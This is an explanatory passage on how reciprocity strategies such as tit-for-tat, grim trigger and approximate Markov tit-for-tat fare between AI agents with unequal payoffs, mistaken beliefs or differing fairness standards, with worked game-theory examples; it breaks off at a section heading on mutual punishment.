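# Reciprocity between AI agents that read their rewards differently

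## Repeated games, tit-for-tat, and how two agents can read the same payoffs differently

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and harm with harm. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats it as a strategy for agents who meet more than once, since only they can reward or punish each other for what happened last time. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a state, a firm or a program. An AI agent usually acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. For instance, it might negotiate a supply contract, and the agent it negotiates with may also be a program.

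Reciprocity is fairly simple when both agents agree on what counts as cooperation, but they may disagree. One may gain much more from a deal than the other, misjudge what the other wants, or have a different idea of a fair split. There are roughly three views of what reciprocity does then, and which is right depends largely on the kind of disagreement. The first is that it still sustains cooperation, because each agent needs only to notice that it loses more than it gains by defecting. The second is that it leads to mutual punishment, because each agent treats its own punishment as a response to the other's defection. The third is that it works only if the agents can change their standard of cooperation or an outsider sets the rules.

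### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells it with two bank robbers in separate cells, who can each confess or keep silent. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both keep silent, both get a token sentence. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both keep silent.

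Each agent can cooperate or defect, and each outcome gives each agent a payoff, a number measuring how good that outcome is for that agent. The dilemma arises whenever an agent's payoffs rank the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: defecting while the other cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating while the other defects. In the example game used from here on, both agents' payoffs follow this order, but their numbers differ. Each cell lists Agent 1's payoff first.

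| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So agent 1 should defect either way, and so should agent 2, given its own payoffs. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which neither agent can gain by changing its move alone. It gives each agent 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give agent 1 a payoff of 3 and agent 2 a payoff of 2.

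In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice many times and can base each move on what happened before. If both know the number of rounds, nothing they do in the last round can earn a later reward or punishment, so both defect there. The second-last round then can't influence the last, so both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore mostly study games without a known last round, and they weight future payoffs by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff one round away counts δ times as much as a payoff now, a payoff two rounds away δ² times as much, and so on. One can also read δ as the probability that another round follows, and the mathematics hardly changes.

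A constant payoff x in every round is then worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation is worth 30 to agent 1 and 20 to agent 2, and endless mutual defection is worth 10 to each. Reciprocity can hold only if δ is high enough that what an agent would lose in future rounds outweighs what it would gain by defecting in one.

A reciprocal strategy is any rule that rewards the other agent's cooperation and punishes its defection. The simplest is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. It became famous after Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, whose results he published in the early 1980s. Tit-for-tat scored highest, then won a second tournament of sixty-three entries, whose designers had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed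 its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives an agent that returns to cooperation, and it is easy to predict. Enthusiasm for it has since cooled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it finished fourteenth of fifty in a mid-2000s anniversary tournament closely modelled on Axelrod's.

Two tit-for-tat players in the example game cooperate and collect 3 and 2 in every round. Against an agent 2 that always defects, a tit-for-tat agent 1 gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The strategy responds only to moves, not to the payoffs or beliefs behind them. That makes it robust in some ways, but it answers a defection the same way whether the other agent acted from greed, acted from fear or considered the move perfectly fair.

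### Unequal payoffs that both agents know

Suppose both agents know the whole table above. Agent 1 gains more from cooperation than agent 2, but defecting is still the better move for both in a single round. The dilemma remains because it depends only on how each agent ranks the four outcomes for itself, not on how their payoffs compare.

Unequal payoffs change how much each agent loses when cooperation breaks down. If both agents start defecting every round, agent 1 loses 2 a round and agent 2 loses 1. The losses also differ if two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and agent 2 defects once by accident. In the next round, agent 1 copies the defection while agent 2 copies agent 1's earlier cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting. Agent 1 gets 0, 5, 0, 5, which averages 2.5 instead of the 3 it got before. Agent 2 gets 4, 0, 4, 0, which averages 2, the same as it got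 from mutual cooperation. Over the long run, agent 2 therefore gains nothing by returning to mutual cooperation, and both agents can work that out from the table.

### Wrong beliefs about the other agent's payoffs

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent can misjudge the other's payoffs without doing any worse, because defecting is its best move whatever the other does. Such errors start to matter when the best move depends on what the other agent will do, as it does in repeated play or when an agent would rather cooperate than exploit the other.

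One payoff table can support several reward interpretations, or readings of what agents gain from each outcome. In *Hypergame Rationalisability*, Trencsenyi (2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and adds an interpretation function, which takes the common game and an agent's attitudes and returns the game as that agent sees it. A self-interested agent keeps the usual ranking. A hostile agent ranks mutual defection above mutual cooperation, and an altruist ranks being exploited first. An agent that weighs both sides' goals ranks mutual cooperation first and exploiting the other second.

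A hypergame is a model of conflict in which each agent plays the game it perceives, and the perceived games differ. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hierarchy of hypergames. In simpler notation than the survey's, a two-agent game is G = (N, A, u), where N is the set of players, A the actions open to each, and u their payoffs.

- Level 0: H⁰ = G. Both agents see the same game, and it is the true one.
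- Level 1: H¹ = {G₁, G₂}. Agent 1 plays G₁ and agent 2 plays G₂, which may differ from each other and from G. Neither agent is aware of any difference, so each assumes that the other sees what it sees.
- Level 2: H² = {H₁, H₂}, where H₁ = {G₁₁, G₁₂} and H₂ = {G₂₁, G₂₂}. Here Gᵢⱼ is the game that agent i believes agent j to be playing. At least one agent knows that the other may see things differently.

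Players can differ in which moves they think are possible, as well as in how they see the payoffs. A standard case in this literature is the fall of France in 1940. The French command considered a German attack on the Maginot Line and one in the north, but not one through the Ardennes. Reinforcing the north was rational in the game the French saw.

In a variant of the example game, both agents like mutual cooperation best. The variant swaps each agent's top two payoffs, so agent 1 gets 5 from mutual cooperation and 3 from exploiting, and agent 2 gets 4 and 2. Each agent knows its own payoffs but wrongly believes that the other still has the original ones and would rather exploit.

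| Moves (agent 1, agent 2) | True game G | G₁, as agent 1 sees it | G₂, as agent 2 sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 5, 4 | 5, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Agent 1 reasons from G₁. In that game, agent 2 does better by defecting whether agent 1 cooperates (4 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). Agent 1 therefore expects agent 2 to defect, and its best reply is to defect too, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Agent 2 reasons the same way from G₂, so both defect and get 1. In the true game, mutual cooperation was also an equilibrium, worth 5 and 4, so neither agent would have gained by defecting alone.

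Each agent correctly predicted that the other would defect. Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, describe such an equilibrium as stable under misperception, meaning that as long as every player does what the others expect, no player has a reason to revise its picture of the game, even if that picture is false.

Watching the payoffs does not help either, because G₁ is wrong only in the two rows where agent 1 cooperates, and G₂ only in the two rows where agent 2 cooperates. Each agent would have to cooperate to discover its mistake, and the mistake keeps it from cooperating. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues, 2024) models learning of this kind. Its agents do not suspect that their payoff tables are wrong. They play, see the true payoffs of the outcome they reached, correct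 that entry and play again, until they learn nothing new from their choices. Errors about outcomes they never reach can stay in the table permanently. The model also announces everyone's payoffs publicly after each round, which gives its agents more information than they would get from seeing only each other's moves.

If both agents played tit-for-tat, they would avoid mutual defection, because tit-for-tat opens with cooperation. But an agent that expects to be exploited has a reason to defect first and then copy the other agent's previous move. If both agents play this cautious variant, they defect on each other indefinitely.

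Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, calls this structure a perceptual dilemma and argues that it had come to fit the Soviet-American arms race better than the prisoner's dilemma did. Each superpower liked mutual reductions best and disarming alone least, but believed that the other would most like to be the only one arming. The new survey evidence is rather indirect, because it comes from members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, who estimated what Soviet and American leaders preferred. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, had more direct survey data from the United States Senate, though surrogates for the political elite answered for the Soviet side. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) recalls a similar, older account by the British foreign secretary Edward Grey, who thought that before 1914 each side had taken the other's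 arms purchases as hostile acts and responded by buying more arms.

Suppose agent 1 moves up a level and understands both the true game and agent 2's mistaken view of it, so that G₁₁ = G and G₁₂ = G₂. It still expects agent 2 to defect in the next round, and defecting is still its best move for that round alone. But it now knows that agent 2 defects out of fear, and that a few rounds of unreciprocated cooperation might correct the error. Agent 1 loses one point in each such round, but if agent 2 starts cooperating, agent 1 gains 4 in every round that follows. Plous ends with a similar proposal, a clear and time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. The time limit makes sense because agent 1 could also face an agent 2 that really does prefer to exploit.

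Mistaken beliefs can also support cooperation, depending on the direction of the error. Trencsenyi used a solver to search for perceived versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and found four. In each, the agent is either altruistic or weighs both sides' goals, and it believes the other agent is one of these two types. Assigning each player any one of the four gives sixteen level-2 hypergames, and in some of them the players misjudge each other but still cooperate.

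### Different standards of a fair outcome

Even if both agents in the original example game have the correct payoff table, and each knows that the other has it, they can still disagree about which pattern of play is the cooperative one. In repeated play, many patterns could qualify, such as always cooperating, taking turns, or mostly cooperating while letting one agent defect now and then without punishment. A welfare function is a rule that scores outcomes for all agents together, so it can be used to choose among these patterns. Agents that follow different welfare functions, each defensible, can aim at different cooperative outcomes. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement.

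A welfare function is defensible only if it meets two requirements. The outcome it picks must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. The function must also be impartial, meaning that swapping the agents' names doesn't change the score. No impartial welfare function favours payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10), so an agent that insists on (1, 11) is being selfish.

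V₁ and V₂ are the agents' average payoffs per round, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement values, which are the payoffs each gets if they fail to agree. In the example game, we treat mutual defection as the failure to agree, so d₁ and d₂ are both 1.

| Welfare function | What it maximises | Its choice in the example game | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V₁ + V₂ | Constant mutual cooperation | 3, 2 |
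| Egalitarian | The smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂, among Pareto-optimal outcomes | Agent 2 defects unpunished one round in five | 2.4, 2.4 |
| Nash | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | Agent 2 defects unpunished one round in twelve | 2.75, 2.17 |

The arithmetic is short. Let agent 2 defect unpunished in a share q of the rounds, with mutual cooperation in the rest. Agent 1 then averages 3 − 3q and agent 2 averages 2 + 2q. The total is 5 − q, which is largest when q is 0, so the utilitarian wants no free defections. The two averages are equal when q is 1/5, at 2.4 each, and any further change would push one of them lower. The Nash product is (2 − 3q)(1 + 2q) = 2 + q − 6q², which peaks at q = 1/12. (With disagreement values of zero it would peak at q = 0, and the Nash function would side with the utilitarian.)

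Several patterns of play tie under the utilitarian criterion, which maximizes the sum of the payoffs. A round in which agent 1 defects while agent 2 cooperates pays them 5 and 0, which adds up to 5, the same total as a round of mutual cooperation. Constant mutual cooperation is the natural choice among the tied patterns because it gives the worse-off agent the most.

All of this comes from the unequal payoffs. If both agents had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constant mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. That outcome has the highest sum, minimum and product, so they would have nothing to disagree about. In the asymmetric case, the repeated game becomes a bargaining problem, a game with several mutually beneficial outcomes that the agents rank differently. Stastny and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two players get something only if they choose the same concert. Bach gives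 them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. The utilitarian picks Bach and the egalitarian picks Stravinsky. The Nash function, with disagreement values of zero, is highest if they toss a coin to choose the concert, which gives them expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

The utilitarian and egalitarian results also depend on the scale of each agent's payoffs. Doubling all of agent 2's payoffs, to 8, 4, 2 and 0, changes neither its ranking of the outcomes nor its best move in any situation. But mutual cooperation now gains each agent 2 points over mutual defection, so agent 2 no longer has a claim to a free round on the egalitarian standard. The utilitarian sum is now highest when agent 2 exploits agent 1 in every round. Only the Nash choice is unchanged, at one round in twelve. The utilitarian and egalitarian functions both assume that a point for one agent is comparable with a point for the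 other, and two agents who use the same function may still disagree about how to convert one agent's points into the other's.

Suppose a utilitarian agent 1 plays an egalitarian agent 2, and both reciprocate in good faith. Four rounds go well. In the fifth, agent 2 takes the defection that its standard allows. Under agent 1's standard, this is an ordinary defection, so agent 1 retaliates in the sixth round. Under agent 2's standard, agent 1 has punished a fair move. Stastny and colleagues observed this confusion in agents they trained. Better information would have solved the problem for the two frightened agents in the perceptual dilemma, but it does little here because neither agent is wrong about a fact.

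### Where the differences come from in AI agents

Separate training is the most direct reason two agents might read the same payoffs differently. Stastny and colleagues imagine two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them, without coordinating with each other. Each system may follow a reasonable view of fairness, yet the companies may find out only in deployment that these views clash. Their experiments give every agent correct knowledge of the other's rewards, which isolates the disagreement over fairness. Outside the laboratory, as they acknowledge, principals may not have trained their systems on the same simulation of the world, and they often have reasons to hide what they want. Separately trained agents are therefore likely to have both wrong beliefs and different standards of fairness, and neither agent can tell from a single defection which of these caused it.

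Even two copies of one model, with the same training, can have different payoffs if their principals instruct them differently. For example, a buyer's agent may be told to get the lowest price this quarter, while a seller's agent is told to keep the customer for years. If neither sees the other's instructions, each has to guess, and a natural guess for the buyer's agent is that the seller also cares mainly about this quarter's price. Beliefs that were right at the start can also become outdated. Varsos and colleagues give the example of a road accident that changes traffic conditions without the agents' knowledge, and they list noisy communication and deliberate deception among the other causes of mistaken beliefs.

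Ambiguous goals lead more often to different standards. A principal who asks for "a fair deal" has not said whether "fair" means the largest total, equal gains or something in between, and in the example game those readings differ on one round in five. The agent has to choose a meaning, and its counterpart, given the same instruction, may choose a different one.

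## The case that reciprocity keeps agents cooperating

On the first of the three views, two agents can cooperate without agreeing on much. Agent 1 doesn't need to know what agent 2 gains from each outcome or why it acts as it does. Agent 1 only has to respond in a way that makes agent 2 worse off if it defects, which agent 2 can work out from its own payoffs.

Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* states the view about as strongly as anyone has. The players need a good enough chance of meeting again. They need not be rational, because successful strategies can also spread through imitation or blind selection. Nor do they need to exchange messages, trust each other or care about each other, and no authority has to enforce anything. His main historical example is the Western Front in the First World War, where the same small units faced each other for long periods and often held their fire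 as long as the other side did, even though their commanders had ordered them to fight. In 1915 one soldier explained that nobody shelled the road behind the enemy's trenches, though ration wagons crowded it, because the enemy would do the same in return.

### What the tournaments showed

In Axelrod's tournaments, every player had agent 1's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat never defects more often than its partner, so it cannot outscore its partner in any match. It won because it got so many other programs to cooperate with it.

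However, some of the programs used random numbers, so the result of a single tournament depends partly on chance. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code for all 63 strategies running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Most of the rest went to a program by Otto Borufsen that had come third in the original. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but has extra rules for getting out of long feuds and for giving up on partners that look random or hostile. To see what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries, Knight and colleagues also added up to four strategies at a time from a pool of 209. Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the almost 79 million resulting tournaments, depending on how many strategies they added.

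This is good evidence that tit-for-tat's win wasn't a fluke, but its opponents suited it. The programs cooperated in 75% of their moves, partly because many designers had written them to cooperate with tit-for-tat after its first win. When all 272 strategies played each other, tit-for-tat fell out of the top sixteen. Researchers had optimised most of the top strategies by machine, and these seem to have done well partly by exploiting weaker opponents, though they still cooperated a great deal with one another. So the tournaments support reciprocity in general more strongly than tit-for-tat in particular, and the support is strongest where most of the other agents reciprocate too.

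Reciprocators can get started as a small minority. Suppose both players in each match have payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ is 0.9, and nearly everyone always defects. Two defectors who meet get 10 each over the whole game. A tit-for-tat player gets 9 against a defector, because it gets 0 in the first round, and 30 against another tit-for-tat player. If a share p of its meetings are with other tit-for-tat players, it averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 once p is above 1/21, or about one meeting in twenty.

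### How patient the agents have to be

An agent's payoff is T when it exploits the other agent, R when both cooperate, P when both defect and S when it is exploited. In the example game, agent 1 has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and agent 2 has T = 4, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

The harshest reciprocal strategy, known as grim trigger, cooperates until the other agent defects once and then defects forever. An agent that faces it can cooperate throughout, which is worth R/(1 − δ). Or it can defect now and live with mutual defection afterwards, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

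R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For agent 1 this is 2/4, so permanent punishment works from a discount factor of 1/2. For agent 2 it is 2/3.

Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly than grim trigger because it lets a defector restore cooperation. An agent facing it can defect once and cooperate in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, after which both cooperate again. Over those two rounds the agent gets T + δS instead of R + δR, so it gains nothing by defecting once if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Tit-for-tat also has to deter permanent defection, which gives the same condition as grim trigger. Because tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round, no more complicated plan does better against it than these two.

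The detour sets the stricter limit for agent 1, at 2/3. The limit for agent 2 is 2/2, or 1, and δ is always below 1. Agent 2 therefore does better by defecting every other round, however patient it is, because it gets 4 from the detour and only 2 + 2δ from cooperating.

| Punishment the agent faces | Condition | Agent 1 cooperates from | Agent 2 cooperates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
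| Tit-for-tat | The above, and δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) | 2/3 | No δ below 1 |
| Three rounds of mutual defection, then a fresh start | (δ + δ² + δ³)(R − P) ≥ T − R | About 0.54 | About 0.81 |

Agent 2 has a weaker reason to cooperate than agent 1 because it loses less when cooperation ends. Both agents gain 2 by defecting once, but mutual defection gives agent 2 only 1 less per round than mutual cooperation, compared with 2 less for agent 1. Whether agent 2 gets more or less than agent 1 overall doesn't matter, because each condition contains only one agent's payoffs, and multiplying all of them by ten leaves the condition unchanged. Agent 2 could be ten times better off than agent 1 in every outcome and would still need a δ of 2/3.

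The tit-for-tat result has a similar explanation. Many definitions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including the one Knight and colleagues use, also require 2R to be greater than T + S, so that two players can't do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. Agent 1's payoffs meet this requirement, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, but agent 2's just miss it because both are 4. The problem doesn't appear in symmetric textbook payoffs, but real agents with different principals may well have payoffs like agent 2's.

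Agent 1 can fix this by punishing for longer. If it answers a defection with a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection and then starts afresh, agent 2 gains 2 once and loses 1 in each of those rounds. Two rounds are not quite enough to deter agent 2 at any δ below 1, but three are enough when δ is at least about 0.81. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies similar strategies in a different setting, where players can revise their moves until a deadline, and reports that they withstand mistakes much better than permanent punishment does.

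If agent 1 punishes defection permanently, it needs to know hardly anything about agent 2's payoffs. As long as agent 2 prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, (T − R)/(T − P) is below 1, so some degree of patience is always enough to sustain cooperation. A shorter punishment has to match the size of agent 2's temptation to defect. If agent 1 doesn't know how large that temptation is, it has to guess, or lengthen the punishment each time it fails to deter defection.

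These conditions are a special case of the folk theorem. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin gave a well-known version with discounting in 1986. For two sufficiently patient players, any pair of average payoffs the game can produce can be sustained in an equilibrium of the repeated game if it gives each player more than that player can guarantee itself. In the example game, each agent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. Averages of 3 and 2 therefore qualify, as do the egalitarian 2.4 each and the Nash function's 2.75 and 2.17. This is encouraging for the first view, since reciprocity can sustain any of these arrangements. But an arrangement that gives agent 1 only 1.1 and agent 2 about 3.27 also qualifies, and the theorem doesn't determine which arrangement the agents will reach.

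### What one mistake does

Now suppose each move has a small chance of coming out wrong because of a software fault, a garbled message or a misread instruction. Two grim-trigger players never recover from the first such error, and two tit-for-tat players do only a little better.

One accidental defection sets off the alternating retaliation described earlier, which lasts until another error. If the agent due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both agents go back to cooperating. If the agent due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until there is another error.

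With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for both players, alternating retaliation averages 2.5 each, down from 3. The long-run average is lower still. There are four possible combinations of moves. Under tit-for-tat, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each repeat themselves, and the two one-sided defections lead to each other, so no two combinations lead to the same place. Errors are equally likely in either direction, so they don't favour any combination. Over a long game the players therefore spend a quarter of their time in each, and each averages

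(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, the first error comes after about fifty rounds. A lower error rate delays the damage but doesn't change the long-run average. In the example game, the averages are 2.25 for agent 1 and 1.75 for agent 2, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with that error rate. The share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which had rules for escaping feuds, came tenth. Knight and colleagues point out that the test is a bit unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have built in more forgiveness if Axelrod had told them there would be errors.

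Game theorists have proposed several strategies that recover faster. The table shows what happens when both agents use the same strategy and agent 2 defects once by accident. C means cooperate, D means defect, and agent 1's move is listed first.

| Strategy | Mistake | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | C, D | D, C | D, D | D, D |
| Tit-for-tat | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
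| Contrite tit-for-tat | C, D | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |

Generous tit-for-tat isn't in the table because it involves chance. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it forgives a defection with some probability g. Every retaliation in a feud then has a chance g of not happening, and the first one that fails to happen ends the feud. More forgiveness means shorter feuds, but too much of it makes defection profitable. There are two limits:

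- A partner that defects once gains T − R, and loses R − S in the next round if the strategy retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. For patient agents, deterrence requires (1 − g)(R − S) ≥ T − R, so g can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).
- A partner that always defects averages gT + (1 − g)P. This must not exceed R, so g can be at most (R − P)/(T − P).

The usual recommendation is the smaller of the two limits. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so the strategy forgives one defection in three, and a feud lasts two retaliations on average. A partner that always defects gets about 2.33 a round, more than the 1 it would get from tit-for-tat but less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

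These formulas use the partner's payoffs, which matters when the two agents' payoffs differ. Agent 2 can forgive agent 1 up to a third of the time. Agent 1 can't forgive agent 2 at all, because agent 2's payoffs make the first limit zero. If each agent assumed its partner's payoffs were the same as its own, agent 1 would be too generous and agent 2 too strict.

Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is in the wrong. After defecting by accident, agent 2 accepts one retaliation without answering it, and both agents then cooperate again. This works very well when agent 2 really did defect, because both agents saw the defection and count agent 2 as in the wrong. But if agent 1 misperceives a cooperative move as a defection, agent 2 treats agent 1's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn.

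Win-stay-lose-shift, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made famous in 1993, uses only the agent's own payoff. It repeats its last move after a good result (T or R) and switches after a bad one (P or S). If agent 2 defects by mistake, agent 1 gets S and switches to defection, while agent 2 gets T and defects again. Both then get P, so both switch back to cooperation. The weakness is that the punishment lasts only one round. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a defector gets T and then P, worth 5 + δ, instead of R twice, worth 3 + 3δ. A single defection therefore gains slightly at any δ below 1. Win-stay-lose-shift also cooperates every other round against a partner that always defects, and is exploited each time.

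A few probabilities are enough to define each of these strategies. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) found that several of the models' choices resembled these strategies.

### Reciprocity without a button for defecting

In most real situations, moves aren't labeled "cooperate" or "defect" as they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that manages a warehouse or fishes a lake makes thousands of small choices, none of which is "defect" by itself. In 2017 Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, then at Facebook's AI research laboratory, published two methods for applying reciprocity in such settings. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward.

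*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) calls the first method approximate Markov tit-for-tat. An agent using it judges its partner's actions by how much the partner stands to gain from them.

1. Before meeting any partner, the agent learns two policies, or complete ways of playing, by playing against a copy of itself. For the cooperative policy, each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards. For the defecting policy, each receives only its own.
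2. In the real game it starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner acts differently from what that policy prescribes, the agent runs simulations to estimate how much the partner gains in total from the deviation, if both cooperate afterwards. It adds this gain to a running debit.
3. While the debit stays below a threshold, the agent keeps cooperating, which allows for estimation errors.
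4. Once the debit passes the threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k turns. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than the debit multiplied by a safety factor α, which is greater than 1.
5. It then clears the debit and returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the example game with δ = 0.9, a defection by agent 2 creates a debit of 2. Agent 2 loses only 1 in each round of mutual defection, so with α just above 1 the method would punish it for three rounds, compared with two for agent 1. Ordinary tit-for-tat cannot adjust the punishment to unequal payoffs in this way. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, under certain assumptions and without noise, a well-informed partner does best by cooperating if δ is high enough. In the example game, their condition requires δ above 1/2 for agent 1 and above 2/3 for agent 2, the same as for permanent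 punishment.

Researchers tested approximate Markov tit-for-tat in Coins, a game in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins. Picking up any coin earns a point, but picking up one of the other player's colour takes two points from that player. Two agents using the method averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two defectors. Against a defector, the method scored 16 points less than defecting would have, whereas unconditional cooperation scored 58 less. Its partner earned 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting. A new agent that learned the game from scratch against it, rewarded only for its own score, learned to cooperate. The same kind of learner exploited a partner that always cooperated.

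A grim-trigger version, which defected forever once its partner departed from the expected action, averaged only 2 points against itself. Two cooperative agents may take different routes to the same coin, and this version treated any difference as defection. Estimating what the partner gains from a deviation largely avoids that problem. However, this requires the agent to estimate its partner's rewards, so the original claim that a reciprocator needn't know them no longer fully holds.

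The second method, from Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, needs much less information during play because the agent looks only at its own reward. This is useful in one of the paper's test games, where two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, and those that swim across to the other side mature and are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish alone, but each agent can only observe how many mature fish reach its side.

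The agent first learns a cooperative and a defecting policy as before. It then simulates many games in which both players cooperate and many in which only it cooperates, and records its own reward in each. It uses these rewards to set a threshold somewhat below what it would normally earn with a cooperator. In the simplest version, the threshold is (1 − α) times its average reward from mutual cooperation plus α times its average reward from being exploited, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures leniency. The agent cooperates whenever its own average reward is above the threshold and defects otherwise. A partner that has lost the agent's goodwill can regain it faster by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to apologising with flowers.

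Two long-run guarantees have been proved for games in which average rewards don't depend on the starting position. If the partner cooperates, both agents end up with the rewards of full cooperation. If the partner permanently pushes the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner ends up with no more than it would get from mutual defection. In the lake game, the agents cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

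Luck can mislead an agent that judges its partner by results. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared both methods in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns 1 point and makes the other player lose 2, so the best joint plan is to hit the ball gently back and forth. The two methods did about equally well. Peysakhovich and Lerer then made the losses random, so that the other player lost 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average loss was the same, but over 1,000 time steps an agent that looked only at its own reward often noticed a defector too late, and its partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the partner still earned 2.5 points more by cooperating, because that method looks at what an action would lead to on average.

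Both methods came from an early stage of this research. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) later trained agents that learned to reciprocate while they played. These agents led selfish learners to cooperate in groups of up to five.

### Agreeing on what a defection is

Under the first view, leniency also leaves room for some disagreement about fairness. Suppose that agent 1 in the example game judges by its own reward. It averages 3 from mutual cooperation and 0 from being exploited, so its threshold is 3(1 − α). If agent 2 defects in a share q of the rounds, agent 1 averages 3 − 3q, which stays above the threshold as long as q is smaller than α. With α = 0.1, agent 1 would tolerate defection in one round in twelve, which the Nash function allows, but not in one round in five, which is the egalitarian share. With α = 0.25,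 it would tolerate both without knowing agent 2's idea of fairness. But a purely selfish agent 2 could also defect just under a quarter of the time without being punished.

The case for reciprocity assumes that both agents classify the same acts as defections. In the prisoner's dilemma, each move is already labelled as cooperation or defection in the payoff table. Lerer and Peysakhovich's games had no such labels, so in both papers they defined cooperation as whatever maximises the sum of the two agents' rewards. They also assumed that the agents could mix different ways of reaching that maximum without losing anything. If this assumption fails, they wrote, the agents must also settle which way to cooperate and how to split the gains, a problem they left to later work.

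Stastny and colleagues' definition of a norm includes the acceptable behaviour, the punishment, and a rule for each agent that determines from the history of play whether a deviation has occurred. The stability conditions specify how hard an agent should punish once its rule identifies a deviation. This punishment works as a deterrent only if the other agent's rule identifies the same act as a deviation, because otherwise the other agent doesn't know which of its moves brought on the punishment.

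## The case that reciprocity turns disagreement into mutual punishment

If two agents disagree about which acts are defections, each may see the other's punishment as an unprovoked defection and punish it in turn. On this view, reciprocity is dangerous when standards differ, because the readiness to retaliate that protects an agent from exploitation also prolongs the conflict.

### Why neither agent has to give way

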